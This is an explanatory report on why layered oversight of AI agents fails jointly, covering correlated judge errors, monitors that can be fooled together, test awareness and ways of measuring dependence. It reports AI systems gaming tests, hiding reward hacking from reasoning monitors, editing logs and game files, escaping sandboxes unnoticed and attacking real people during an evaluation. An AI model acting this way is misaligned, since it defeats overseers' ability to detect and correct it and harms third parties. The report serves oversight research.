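The judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which had done better on the multiple-choice test. Across all the judges, the correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Part of this correlation reflects accuracy, because the more accurate models were also more similar to the judges. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between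 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The model marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated most models less accurate than itself, especially those related to it. It also underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had missed. Having a different model judge a model's work doesn't avoid this problem if the two make similar mistakes.

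### What is a panel of judges worth?

A common way to express the lost independence is to convert a panel into an equivalent number of independent judges. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, that number is:

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority opinion of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

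All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Rewording the instructions barely changed the correlation between their errors, and asking the models to reason step by step increased it. Keeping only the best judge from each family left the equivalent of 1.9 independent judges, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items. More sophisticated voting methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors, except for one that helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

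In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The judges chose the better response in each of 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88% |
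| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 71% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 92% |

Using judges from three developers gave no more independence than using judges from one. GPT, Claude and Grok all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Mixing strong and weak models added independence, although the mixed panel was slightly less accurate in this test than the three strongest judges. On 300 pairs from a dataset of safety preferences, the mixed panel was the most accurate, at 71% compared with 68% for GPT, Claude and Grok.

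Errors in the answer key may inflate the correlation for the strongest judges, because when the key is wrong, judges who all answer correctly are all marked wrong. If 2% of the key were wrong and the three judges made their other errors independently, the measured correlation would still be about 0.23. For it to reach 0.56 this way, nearly 5% of the key would have to be wrong, which is high but not impossible. Hossain and colleagues found that random label changes made little difference, but they tested this on the small models, which make so many errors of their own that a few bad labels barely affect the correlation.

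Other evidence suggests that bad labels are not the main cause of shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found average correlations between 0.60 and 0.83, depending on the method of calculation, in the errors of 15 models making numerical estimates. An audit flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the shared error by only about 5%. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters.

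The correlation between two models' errors can change a lot from one task to another. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude's and Gemini's errors on 62 tasks, while several other models had correlations around 0.90 with one another. But in Kohli's panel, the Claude and Gemini models had the highest correlation of any pair, at 0.60.

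Measuring how often pairs of checkers fail together also isn't enough to show how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 maths problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs. The 5.2% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 17 problems, but no vote among the models' answers could have solved any of them. A company should therefore count the cases that every checker gets wrong, as well as comparing checkers two at a time.

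### Do benchmark errors predict oversight errors?

AI systems share errors outside ordinary quizzes too. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) used factual and reasoning questions along with tasks closer to real oversight, such as spotting deceptive answers and unsafe plans by AI agents. Errors by Claude Sonnet and Gemini had a correlation of 0.60. The study included oversight tasks, and quiz results without them could be a poor guide to oversight, because a monitor that gets a science question wrong may still recognise harmful code.

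It is harder to predict which monitors an attacker can fool together. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested this on payments. The study paired each of four small models with each of three sources, making twelve monitors, and each monitor checked a proposed payment against its source. The sources were the invoice email, the company's record of the supplier, and the supplier's own web portal.

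Zanolini compared how often each pair of monitors failed together in two rounds of attacks with several possible predictors. Reading the same source had a correlation of 0.75 with joint failure in the first round and 0.70 in the second. Using the same model family (−0.10 and 0.01) and shared errors on ordinary payments (0.14 and −0.11) were both poor predictors.

This supports the objection, with two qualifications. The monitors made few mistakes on ordinary payments, so there was little to base predictions on. The design also favoured the source as an explanation, because a forged invoice could reach only the monitors that read the invoice. Even so, the attacker could reach all twelve monitors through the agent's explanation of the payment, and this almost never persuaded any of them to approve a fraud. A company can use benchmark results as a warning that its monitors may share errors,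 but it has to attack the actual monitors to learn which ones fail together.

### Giving checkers different information

Zanolini's results support having checkers read different sources, as in the redesigned Friday payment. One rule approved a payment only if monitors reading at least two different sources approved it. In the second round, it held up 0.9% of correct payments under attack, compared with 7.4% for the best vote-counting rule. Both rules let through about 0.1% of frauds.

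The remedy has limits, because text in the agent's explanation made many of the small models reject correct payments, whichever source they read. In one attack, only two monitors still approved the correct payment, and both read the invoice. A forged invoice could have produced the same two approvals for a fraud, so no rule based on the twelve verdicts could distinguish the correct payment from the fraud. Adding a simple program that compares payment details with the supplier record, and isn't affected by persuasive text, solved the problem for the attacks that Zanolini tested.

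Some failures do not show up in a single transcript, so adding more monitors that read the same transcript will not catch them. To find out whether an agent's answer reveals a secret, for instance, an overseer may need to change the secret, run the agent again and compare the answers. According to *The Oversight Gap* (2026), monitors told to imagine the second run did no better than chance. Giving a monitor the missing value without a procedure for using it raised accuracy to only 68%.

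Changing the form of the task helps less than changing the information. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated descriptions of programs into precise logical specifications. Among pairs of wrong specifications, using two different formal languages reduced the share that made the same mistake from 25% to 22% on one benchmark and from 10% to 6% on another.

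### Adding a person

People's mistakes only partly overlap with models' mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items and took the most common answer among three people for each item. These answers were right 62.5% of the time, and Claude Sonnet's were right 65.3% of the time. They were both wrong on the same items, about 22% of the total, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between people's and models' errors was 0.41, lower than the 0.60 between the two models' errors.

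Someone who always knew whether to trust the committee or the model would have been right 78% of the time, but nobody knows this in advance. The researchers tried many ways of choosing, mostly based on how confident each side was, and on average these did slightly worse than relying on the better side alone. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a small success with this approach in an earlier fact-checking experiment, where sending people the cases on which the AI was least confident raised accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

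Showing people the model's suggestions can remove much of the benefit of asking them. The committees were right on 36.7% of the items that Sonnet got wrong when they worked without help, but on only 20.6% when they saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet. Their overall accuracy barely changed, because they did better on the items that Sonnet got right. But the share of all items that both Sonnet and the committees got wrong rose from about 22% to 28%.

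The comparison wasn't a controlled experiment, so something other than the suggestions may have contributed. It still gives the invented company a good reason to have its engineer judge the code before reading the monitors' reports. The engineer also has to be good enough at the task. On nine datasets in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), AI was on average 19 percentage points more accurate than people.

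### When every agent leaves the check to another

A group of agents can miss a danger that each of them would have caught alone. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of nine that ran on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both.

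In each team, a manager divided the work among eight programmers. The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases of sepsis than those built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, about 35 for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

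Much of the sepsis gap came from *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the program and were less likely than single agents to test the whole program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed sick patients. When they did discover this, they were less likely to try to fix it. Single agents had an average advantage of 24 points over teams across the five models tested. The advantage was only 4 points among runs that matched on whether any agent tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap.

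That figure describes a statistical association. Another model labelled the behaviours knowing how each run had turned out, which may have influenced its labels. The explanation was also weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

Adding reviewers did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. A group chat helped some models on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any file, and to have the manager write a document of safety requirements before dividing the work. This combination brought the teams back to roughly the level of single agents on the sepsis task and, for every model except Opus 4.6, close to that level on the news task.

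Having a safety lead seems to make somebody test the whole program, while the document seems to make the programmers more cautious in their own parts without leading them to test more. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams built on other models may respond differently. The safety lead ran on the same model as the rest of the team, so although it can carry out a check the others would have skipped, it will probably miss anything the model tends to get wrong.

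## What can defeat several layers of AI oversight at once?

The invented company could buy its monitors from different developers, give them different information and hire an excellent engineer to review their reports. The monitors and the engineer could all still miss a harmful change if the agent behaves well only during tests, leaves its shortcuts out of its written reasoning, or edits the records that everyone relies on. Unintentional errors shared between models mostly threaten checks made by similar models, but a cause in the agent or its training can weaken checks that have almost nothing in common.

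### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai compare a single safety technique that fails with probability 0.01 to ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If harm requires all ten to fail and they fail independently, the risk is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the risk is 0.1, ten times the risk of relying on the single technique.

Ten techniques can lose their advantage over a single, more reliable one even when their failures are far from perfectly correlated. Suppose each of the ten fails with probability 0.1, and a tenth of those failures come from a cause that defeats all ten. Under the beta-factor model, the probability that all ten fail together is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, plus a negligible chance that they fail by coincidence. The ten together are therefore no better than a single technique that fails with probability 0.01.

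Dung and Mai then ask which conditions could defeat each of seven techniques for building or training a safe system. Three of them train a model on judgements of its answers. The judgements come from people in *human feedback* and from another model following written rules in *AI feedback*. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, the supervisor is less capable than the model being trained, and developers hope the model will end up better than its supervisor.

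In *debate*, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In *iterated amplification*, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and the developer trains a stronger AI on the combined result. In *representation engineering*, researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or suppress those patterns. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals.

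Among the seven conditions, a high *safety tax* means that a technique makes systems so expensive or so much less capable that developers won't use it. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when narrow training, for instance on insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated areas. Early deception means that a model starts pretending to share its developers' aims before the safety training has worked. Poor generalisation means that good behaviour learned in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

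| Can this condition defeat the technique? | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High safety tax | No | No | No | ? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Extreme or sudden gains in capability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Early deception | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
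| Collusion between AI systems | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | ? | No |
| Emergent misalignment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Poor generalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The three feedback techniques are the cheapest to use and share the most weaknesses. All five conditions that can defeat human feedback can also defeat the other two techniques, so adding those techniques protects against none of the five. Representation engineering fits into the same kind of training and protects against three of them, but early deception and poor generalisation could still defeat all four techniques.

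Debate could expose deception, so Dung and Mai recommend research on combining it with representation engineering. Nobody has yet shown that debate works for training a leading model. Even if it does, poor generalisation could defeat both debate and representation engineering. Scientist AI is the only technique in the table that avoids that problem, but it would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a strong reason not to build it.

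### How far can the table be trusted?

Most of the entries are based on argument, and Dung and Mai call their analysis highly exploratory. A "yes" means only that the condition creates a non-negligible chance of failure. Nobody can therefore calculate a joint failure probability from the number of shared weaknesses, and one likely condition could matter more than five unlikely ones.

A "no" can also mean two different things. Debate gets a "no" for early deception because an opponent might expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering gets a "no" for collusion because it works on one model at a time, but this doesn't mean it would catch two models colluding.

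The paper is also inconsistent in places. According to the table, neither deception nor collusion can defeat iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai write in the text that AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. If the text is right, early deception threatens five of the seven techniques instead of four. They also call capability gains a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text but mark this as unclear in the table. When they recommend pairing representation engineering with debate, they make the pair look safer than it is by describing deception as representation engineering's only weakness, although they earlier called poor generalisation a key one.

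Experimental evidence supports the general worry. Dung and Mai cite Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who gave models a *backdoor*, a hidden habit of misbehaving whenever the prompt contained a particular trigger. Human feedback, training on examples of good answers and training on deliberately difficult prompts could not reliably remove it, even in combination. The experiment shows three training layers failing for one reason, but it doesn't show how often such habits arise by themselves, because the researchers planted the backdoor on purpose.

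The largest gap is that Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, safety tests and governance. They call these measures promising additions because the measures work so differently from training. Whether the measures also fail differently depends on causes that the table doesn't cover.

### A model that suspects a test

Before releasing a model, a developer may run hundreds of behavioural tests on everything from fraud to sabotage, perhaps written by different teams. All of these tests depend on the model behaving as it would in real use, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently.

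Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility in nearly every run of one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the institute's findings. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the American level within a few months.

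A model's suspicion that it is being tested is harmless if it doesn't change what the model does. Anthropic looked for signs inside its models that this suspicion had affected a decision, and found them in more than 40% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with about a third for three earlier models. But the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company says little about whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

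How reliable the tests are together depends on whether the agent's suspicion in one test is independent of its suspicion in the others. Suppose the invented company thinks there is a 5% chance that its agent would leak customer data, and gives it five tests. Each test has a 90% chance of catching a leaky agent that suspects nothing. The agent has a 40% chance of recognising any given test, and always behaves well when it does.

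The AI has a 40% chance of recognising each of the five tests, and a test it doesn't recognise still has a 10% chance of missing the problem. If it recognises each test independently, a single test misses the problem with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46, and all five miss it with probability 0.46⁵, or about 2%. If one giveaway, such as the same fictional company name, reveals either all five tests or none, they all miss the problem about 40% of the time. A perfect score would lower the company's estimate of the chance that the AI has the problem from 5% to about 0.1% in the first case, but only to about 2% in the second. Adding fifty more tests with the same giveaway would barely change the second figure.

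The example assumes that suspicion improves behaviour, and the evidence for this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task designed to tempt models into cheating, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative, but a fall as large as Fable 5.2's would make a test badly misleading.

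*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent doing a long task meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests than in the real situations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's objective to it shifted its results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting them in opposite directions.

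The models with the largest gaps were also those that most often guessed the objective wrongly. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in deployment. If several tests invite the same wrong guess, they will all be wrong together, but by raising false alarms rather than by missing unsafe behavior.

A model that believes it is being tested can also do real damage. In July 2026, during an AISI evaluation of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that in simulated replays of the situation, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real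 people. The investigators found similar results in other companies' models. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the scene as fake.

Newer models behaved better in tests that followed the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the reason, which could be improved training or a better ability to recognize tests. The tests alone can't show which explanation is right, because either would produce good scores.

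Not every layer has this weakness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits in which somebody tries to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests and audits rely largely on invented situations. Monitoring real use doesn't, because it records what the model does in that use, whatever the model believes about its surroundings. But it can detect a problem only once the model is in use.

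Seemingly separate parts of a developer's safety argument can depend on tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for thinking severe, hidden misalignment across all situations very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately bad training, the way the company trained the current models, and an assessment of their alignment. Undetected test awareness could weaken at least two of these, the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models, because that experience comes partly from testing. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

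### Training that hides what it should remove

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. This channel is useful because a model may describe a plan that its actions alone would not reveal, but only as long as training doesn't give the model a reason to write something else.

Google described an accident of this kind in October 2026. In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for *reward hacking* (scoring well without really doing the task) also acted on the model's written reasoning. According to the passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of hacking, measured by how often hacking-related terms appeared, fell by 61%. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at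 the start to 36.4% by the end.

Together these figures give a rough idea of what a monitor would have seen. If the signs of hacking track the actual number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

Shortcuts that the model didn't mention quadrupled, while those it mentioned fell by a tenth. The model was cheating more, but a count of mentioned shortcuts would have shown a slight improvement, and a count of suspicious words would have shown a large one.

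This is one small run, and the penalty may not have caused all of these changes. But in a similar run after Google had removed the penalty's access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the accident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

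The damage extends to every layer that reads the same text. At the invented company, the monitor, the engineer who checks its reports and an outside investigator called in after a loss would all be looking for a plan that the agent no longer writes down. A second monitor from a different developer wouldn't help if it read the same text, but one that reads the code itself might still catch the shortcut.

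Training can have a similar effect without touching the reasoning at all. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns a reward for completing its task and pays a penalty when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. If breaking the rule raises the expected reward by g, the monitor catches it with probability q and the penalty is L, the violation pays whenever:

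g > qL

With g = 1 and L = 10, training discourages violations that the monitor catches more than one time in ten and encourages those it catches less often. A larger penalty lowers this threshold, but it can discourage every violation only if the monitor has some chance of catching each one. Baum adds that an agent may learn to respect rules in situations that look like safety training and to treat them as obstacles elsewhere. Such an agent would pass the tests that developers use to check whether the training worked.

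The same logic applies to several monitors, because training removes the violations that any of them catches. Suppose an agent commits 1,000 violations before training. Two monitors each miss 1% of the 900 that are easy to catch and 50% of the 100 that are hard to catch, independently within each group. About 25 violations, or 2.5% of the total, escape both monitors.

Now suppose that training eliminates 99% of the easy violations and none of the hard ones. The agent then commits 109 violations. The monitors, which have not changed, detect 84, down from 975, but both still miss 25, which is now 23% of the total. If the agent also switches from easy violations to hard ones, as the model in Google's run may have done, more will get past the monitors.

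Baum's argument is theoretical and doesn't show how strong the effect is when training any actual model. It depends on the developer using the monitor's verdicts as a training signal. If the developer only reads the verdicts, the effect doesn't arise, at least until somebody changes the training in response.

Written reasoning is also becoming less useful to monitors for reasons other than penalties. AISI found that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model it had tested could solve problems that would take about six minutes. A model that can solve harder problems without written working has less need to write down anything a monitor could use. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching, as 凤凰网科技 also reports.

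Developers may not notice such changes as they happen. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, but nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark that measures this skill did not exist yet.

### A record that the AI can change

Suppose the invented company asks its agent to reduce the number of failed payments. The agent could repair the software, or it could edit the log to show failed payments as successful. The dashboard, weekly report, automatic alarm and monitor's summary all take their figures from that log, so they would all show success.

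In what safety researchers call *measurement tampering*, an AI system interferes with measurements so that they show a good result it hasn't achieved. Extra measurements are little help if they all come from one log, because tampering with that log can falsify all of them.

An altered log is harder to notice than a failed power supply, though, because a power failure stops the machines. When an agent falsifies a log, every screen shows that things are going well, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

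Training can also reinforce tampering. If a developer rewards an agent whenever the log shows a successful payment, the agent earns the same reward for editing the log as for repairing the software. If editing is easier, training will make it more common. The false record then defeats both the training layer and the monitoring that was supposed to check it.

In an early demonstration, Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. o3 never won by normal play and hacked its environment in 88% of its runs. An older model, o1-preview, tried to hack its environment in 36% of 123 runs.

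In that game, the file was both the board and the record of the result. Anyone who examined only the final position, even with several chess programs, would have concluded that the model had won. A separate log of the model's commands would have revealed the edit.

AISI describes giving a later model a test of hacking skills that staff had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into the institute's own testing systems. This triggered a security alert. The attempt did no damage and leaked no information, but a model with access to those systems might have been able to change the evidence its evaluators relied on.

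OpenAI has reported agents that tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken monitoring inside the company. According to 凤凰网科技, the agents' reasoning remained transparent, and METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning. If an agent's reasoning reveals a plan to change the log, overseers can still use that reasoning to check on the agent.

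The chess model had a goal and a writable file, and the model in AISI's test had a task with no honest solution. Both cases can be explained without a plan to deceive overseers over weeks or months. These cases and the improvement in models' skills suggest that a more capable system might falsify records to carry out such a plan and keep the records consistent with one another, but this is an inference. A monitor that relies on a false log will be wrong whether the agent falsified it to mislead the monitor or only to get a better score.

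### How much do current layers still catch?

By most accounts, monitoring still catches a good deal of bad behaviour. At the end of Google's accidental training run, the model still mentioned almost two thirds of its shortcuts. A security alert exposed an attempt to get into AISI's systems. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

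AISI's sandbox tests give an idea of how layers combine today. A *sandbox* is a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. AISI asked models to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, about 16% of its runs there ended in an unnoticed escape, and its refusals stopped far more runs than the monitor did.

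AISI had switched off the model's other safeguards, so a released version would face more layers than these. The monitor also caught nearly every case in which an escape required the most complicated series of actions. But most of the attempts were stopped by the model's own refusals, which are a product of training, and a model that refuses because it suspects a test might not refuse in real use. The test therefore can't fully establish how strong that layer is.

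Google's evidence has a similar limit. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it to do so. That is encouraging, but in AISI's tests the same model wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

The current level of AI monitorability is more reassuring than the trend. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They had described the danger in May 2026 in a study drawing on 25 expert interviews, which AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* introduces. The study covered auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The interviews were opinions about the future. By December,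 AISI had measurements for part of the argument, although its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still deals mostly with models under test conditions.

These trends may be linked. Recognising a test, solving a problem without writing it down and finding where a log is stored all become easier as a model becomes more capable. Mythos 5.2, which often suspected it was being tested, also had the highest rate of unnoticed escapes in the sandbox test. If general capability drives all three trends, the layers will tend to weaken in the same generation of models. A developer who watches only one layer may then underestimate how much protection the others have lost.

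Researchers have separately observed AI systems pretending in order to pass tests, hiding their reasoning and falsifying records, mostly during testing or in small training runs. No system in these cases combined all three in a single plan, and at least one verification channel usually still worked.

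## How can layered oversight be built and tested against joint failure?

Reactor engineers list what their pumps have in common before they calculate how often the pumps fail together. A company can do the same for the oversight of an AI agent that maintains its payment software. Suppose the agent has four layers of oversight. A monitoring model reads each change to the code, a second model reviews the agent's written reasoning, and an engineer approves or rejects the change. Once a year, an outside auditor reviews all the changes again.

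These layers look very different, but they have several coupling factors. One is the *base model*, the trained model that an AI product runs on.

| What the layers share | Monitoring model | Reasoning review | Engineer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A log that the agent can edit | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it | Reads it |
| The agent's base model | Runs on it | Runs on it | Reads both models' reports | Reads both models' reports |
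| The agent's account of its work | Doesn't use it | Relies on it | Reads it | Reads a summary |
| The company's staff | Follows their instructions | Follows their instructions | Is one of them | Gets records from them |
| The company's money | Licence fee | Licence fee | Salary | Audit fee |

The log is the worst of these dependencies, because all four layers use it as evidence and the agent can change it.

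A single event can defeat most of a system's protections, even when they look separate. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an American bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one and the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, leaving a single low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation.

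To compare possible repairs, the company can make rough guesses about 1,000 harmful changes.

| Kind of harmful change | Number | Monitoring model misses | Reasoning review misses | Engineer misses | Auditor misses | All four miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has falsified the log | 40 | All | All | All | All | 40 |
| The base model has a blind spot | 60 | All | All | 60% | 50% | 18 |
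| Any other | 900 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 3 |

The engineer does worse on the second kind than on the third because the engineer receives two reassuring reports before looking at the code. In total, about 61 harmful changes get past every layer. Individually, the layers miss 19%, 28%, 35% and 52% of the changes, so the product rule would have predicted about 10.

| Design | Harmful changes that all layers miss, per 1,000 |
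|---|---|
| Original | 61 |
| A fifth layer that reads the same log and catches 90% of everything else | 42 |
| A different developer's model for the reasoning review | 52 |
| The engineer judges the code before reading any reports | 52 |
| A log that the agent can't edit | 25 |
| The last three changes together | 11 |

Protecting the log helps more than adding an excellent fifth layer, because a falsified log is a common cause of failure. As in the beta-factor model, that common cause sets a minimum joint failure rate, here 40 in 1,000. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for safeguards on generative AI, proves that improving the layers one by one can't guarantee a lower rate either.

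To protect the log, the company can have the machine that runs the agent copy every command to a second computer. That computer accepts new entries but no edits, and the agent has no account on it. The company can get its list of payments from the bank. A dishonest administrator could still alter the second computer, so it is a shared dependency too. The example therefore assumes that everyone still believes 4 of the 40 falsified records.

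The auditor's share of the benefit comes only after a change goes live. The three layers that act before then let through about 81 harmful changes in 1,000 in the original design and about 19 in the redesign.

The example also assumes that the other developer's model still misses half of what the original model misses. Changing suppliers often adds less independence than it seems to. NRC's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* notes that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. It mentions a 1998 event at one plant in which a motor-driven pump and a turbine-driven pump both failed because of their packing, the material that seals the shaft.

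### Measuring whether two layers fail together

Measurements need to replace guesses like these. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to get them for software that AI models write, defend and test. IEEE 1012, a standard for independent checking, covers whether the checkers are technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem points out that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

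The paper lists six things that two AI systems may share: training data, an ancestor model, training methods, tools and instructions, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Buying a system from another developer changes the training methods and perhaps the ancestor, but much of the training data will usually be the same. The standard is the hardest to diversify. If the specification permits a harmful payment, code that makes the payment will pass every check against the specification, including a mathematical proof.

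Ghanem measures dependence with a *coincident-failure ratio*:

ρ = escape rate / (flaw rate × miss rate)

The flaw rate is the share of the agent's changes that contain a flaw, and the escape rate is the share that contain a flaw and get past the monitor. The miss rate is measured on a separate set of flaws that someone other than the agent planted. A ratio of 1 means the failures are independent, and a higher ratio means the monitor is worse at catching the agent's flaws than the planted ones.

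Suppose 50 of the agent's 1,000 changes are flawed and the monitor misses 15 of them, for an escape rate of 0.015. It also misses 20 of 200 planted flaws, a miss rate of 0.1. The ratio is then 0.015 ÷ (0.05 × 0.1), or 3. A company that had tested the monitor only on planted flaws would expect 5 flawed changes to get through, but 15 do. With so few cases, the 95% range for the ratio is about 1.7 to 5.4.

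Ghanem recommends calculating the ratio separately for each kind of flaw, repeating the measurement whenever a model changes, and keeping the planted flaws secret. The paper reports no experiment, and the ratio can mislead. If the planted flaws are easier to spot, the ratio will rise above 1 even if the two systems share nothing. Somebody also has to find the flaws that the monitor missed, and any that nobody finds will make the monitor look more independent than it is. The ratio also doesn't measure how many flaws the monitor catches, so a useless monitor that misses nine flaws in ten, whoever made them, would still have the ideal ratio of 1.

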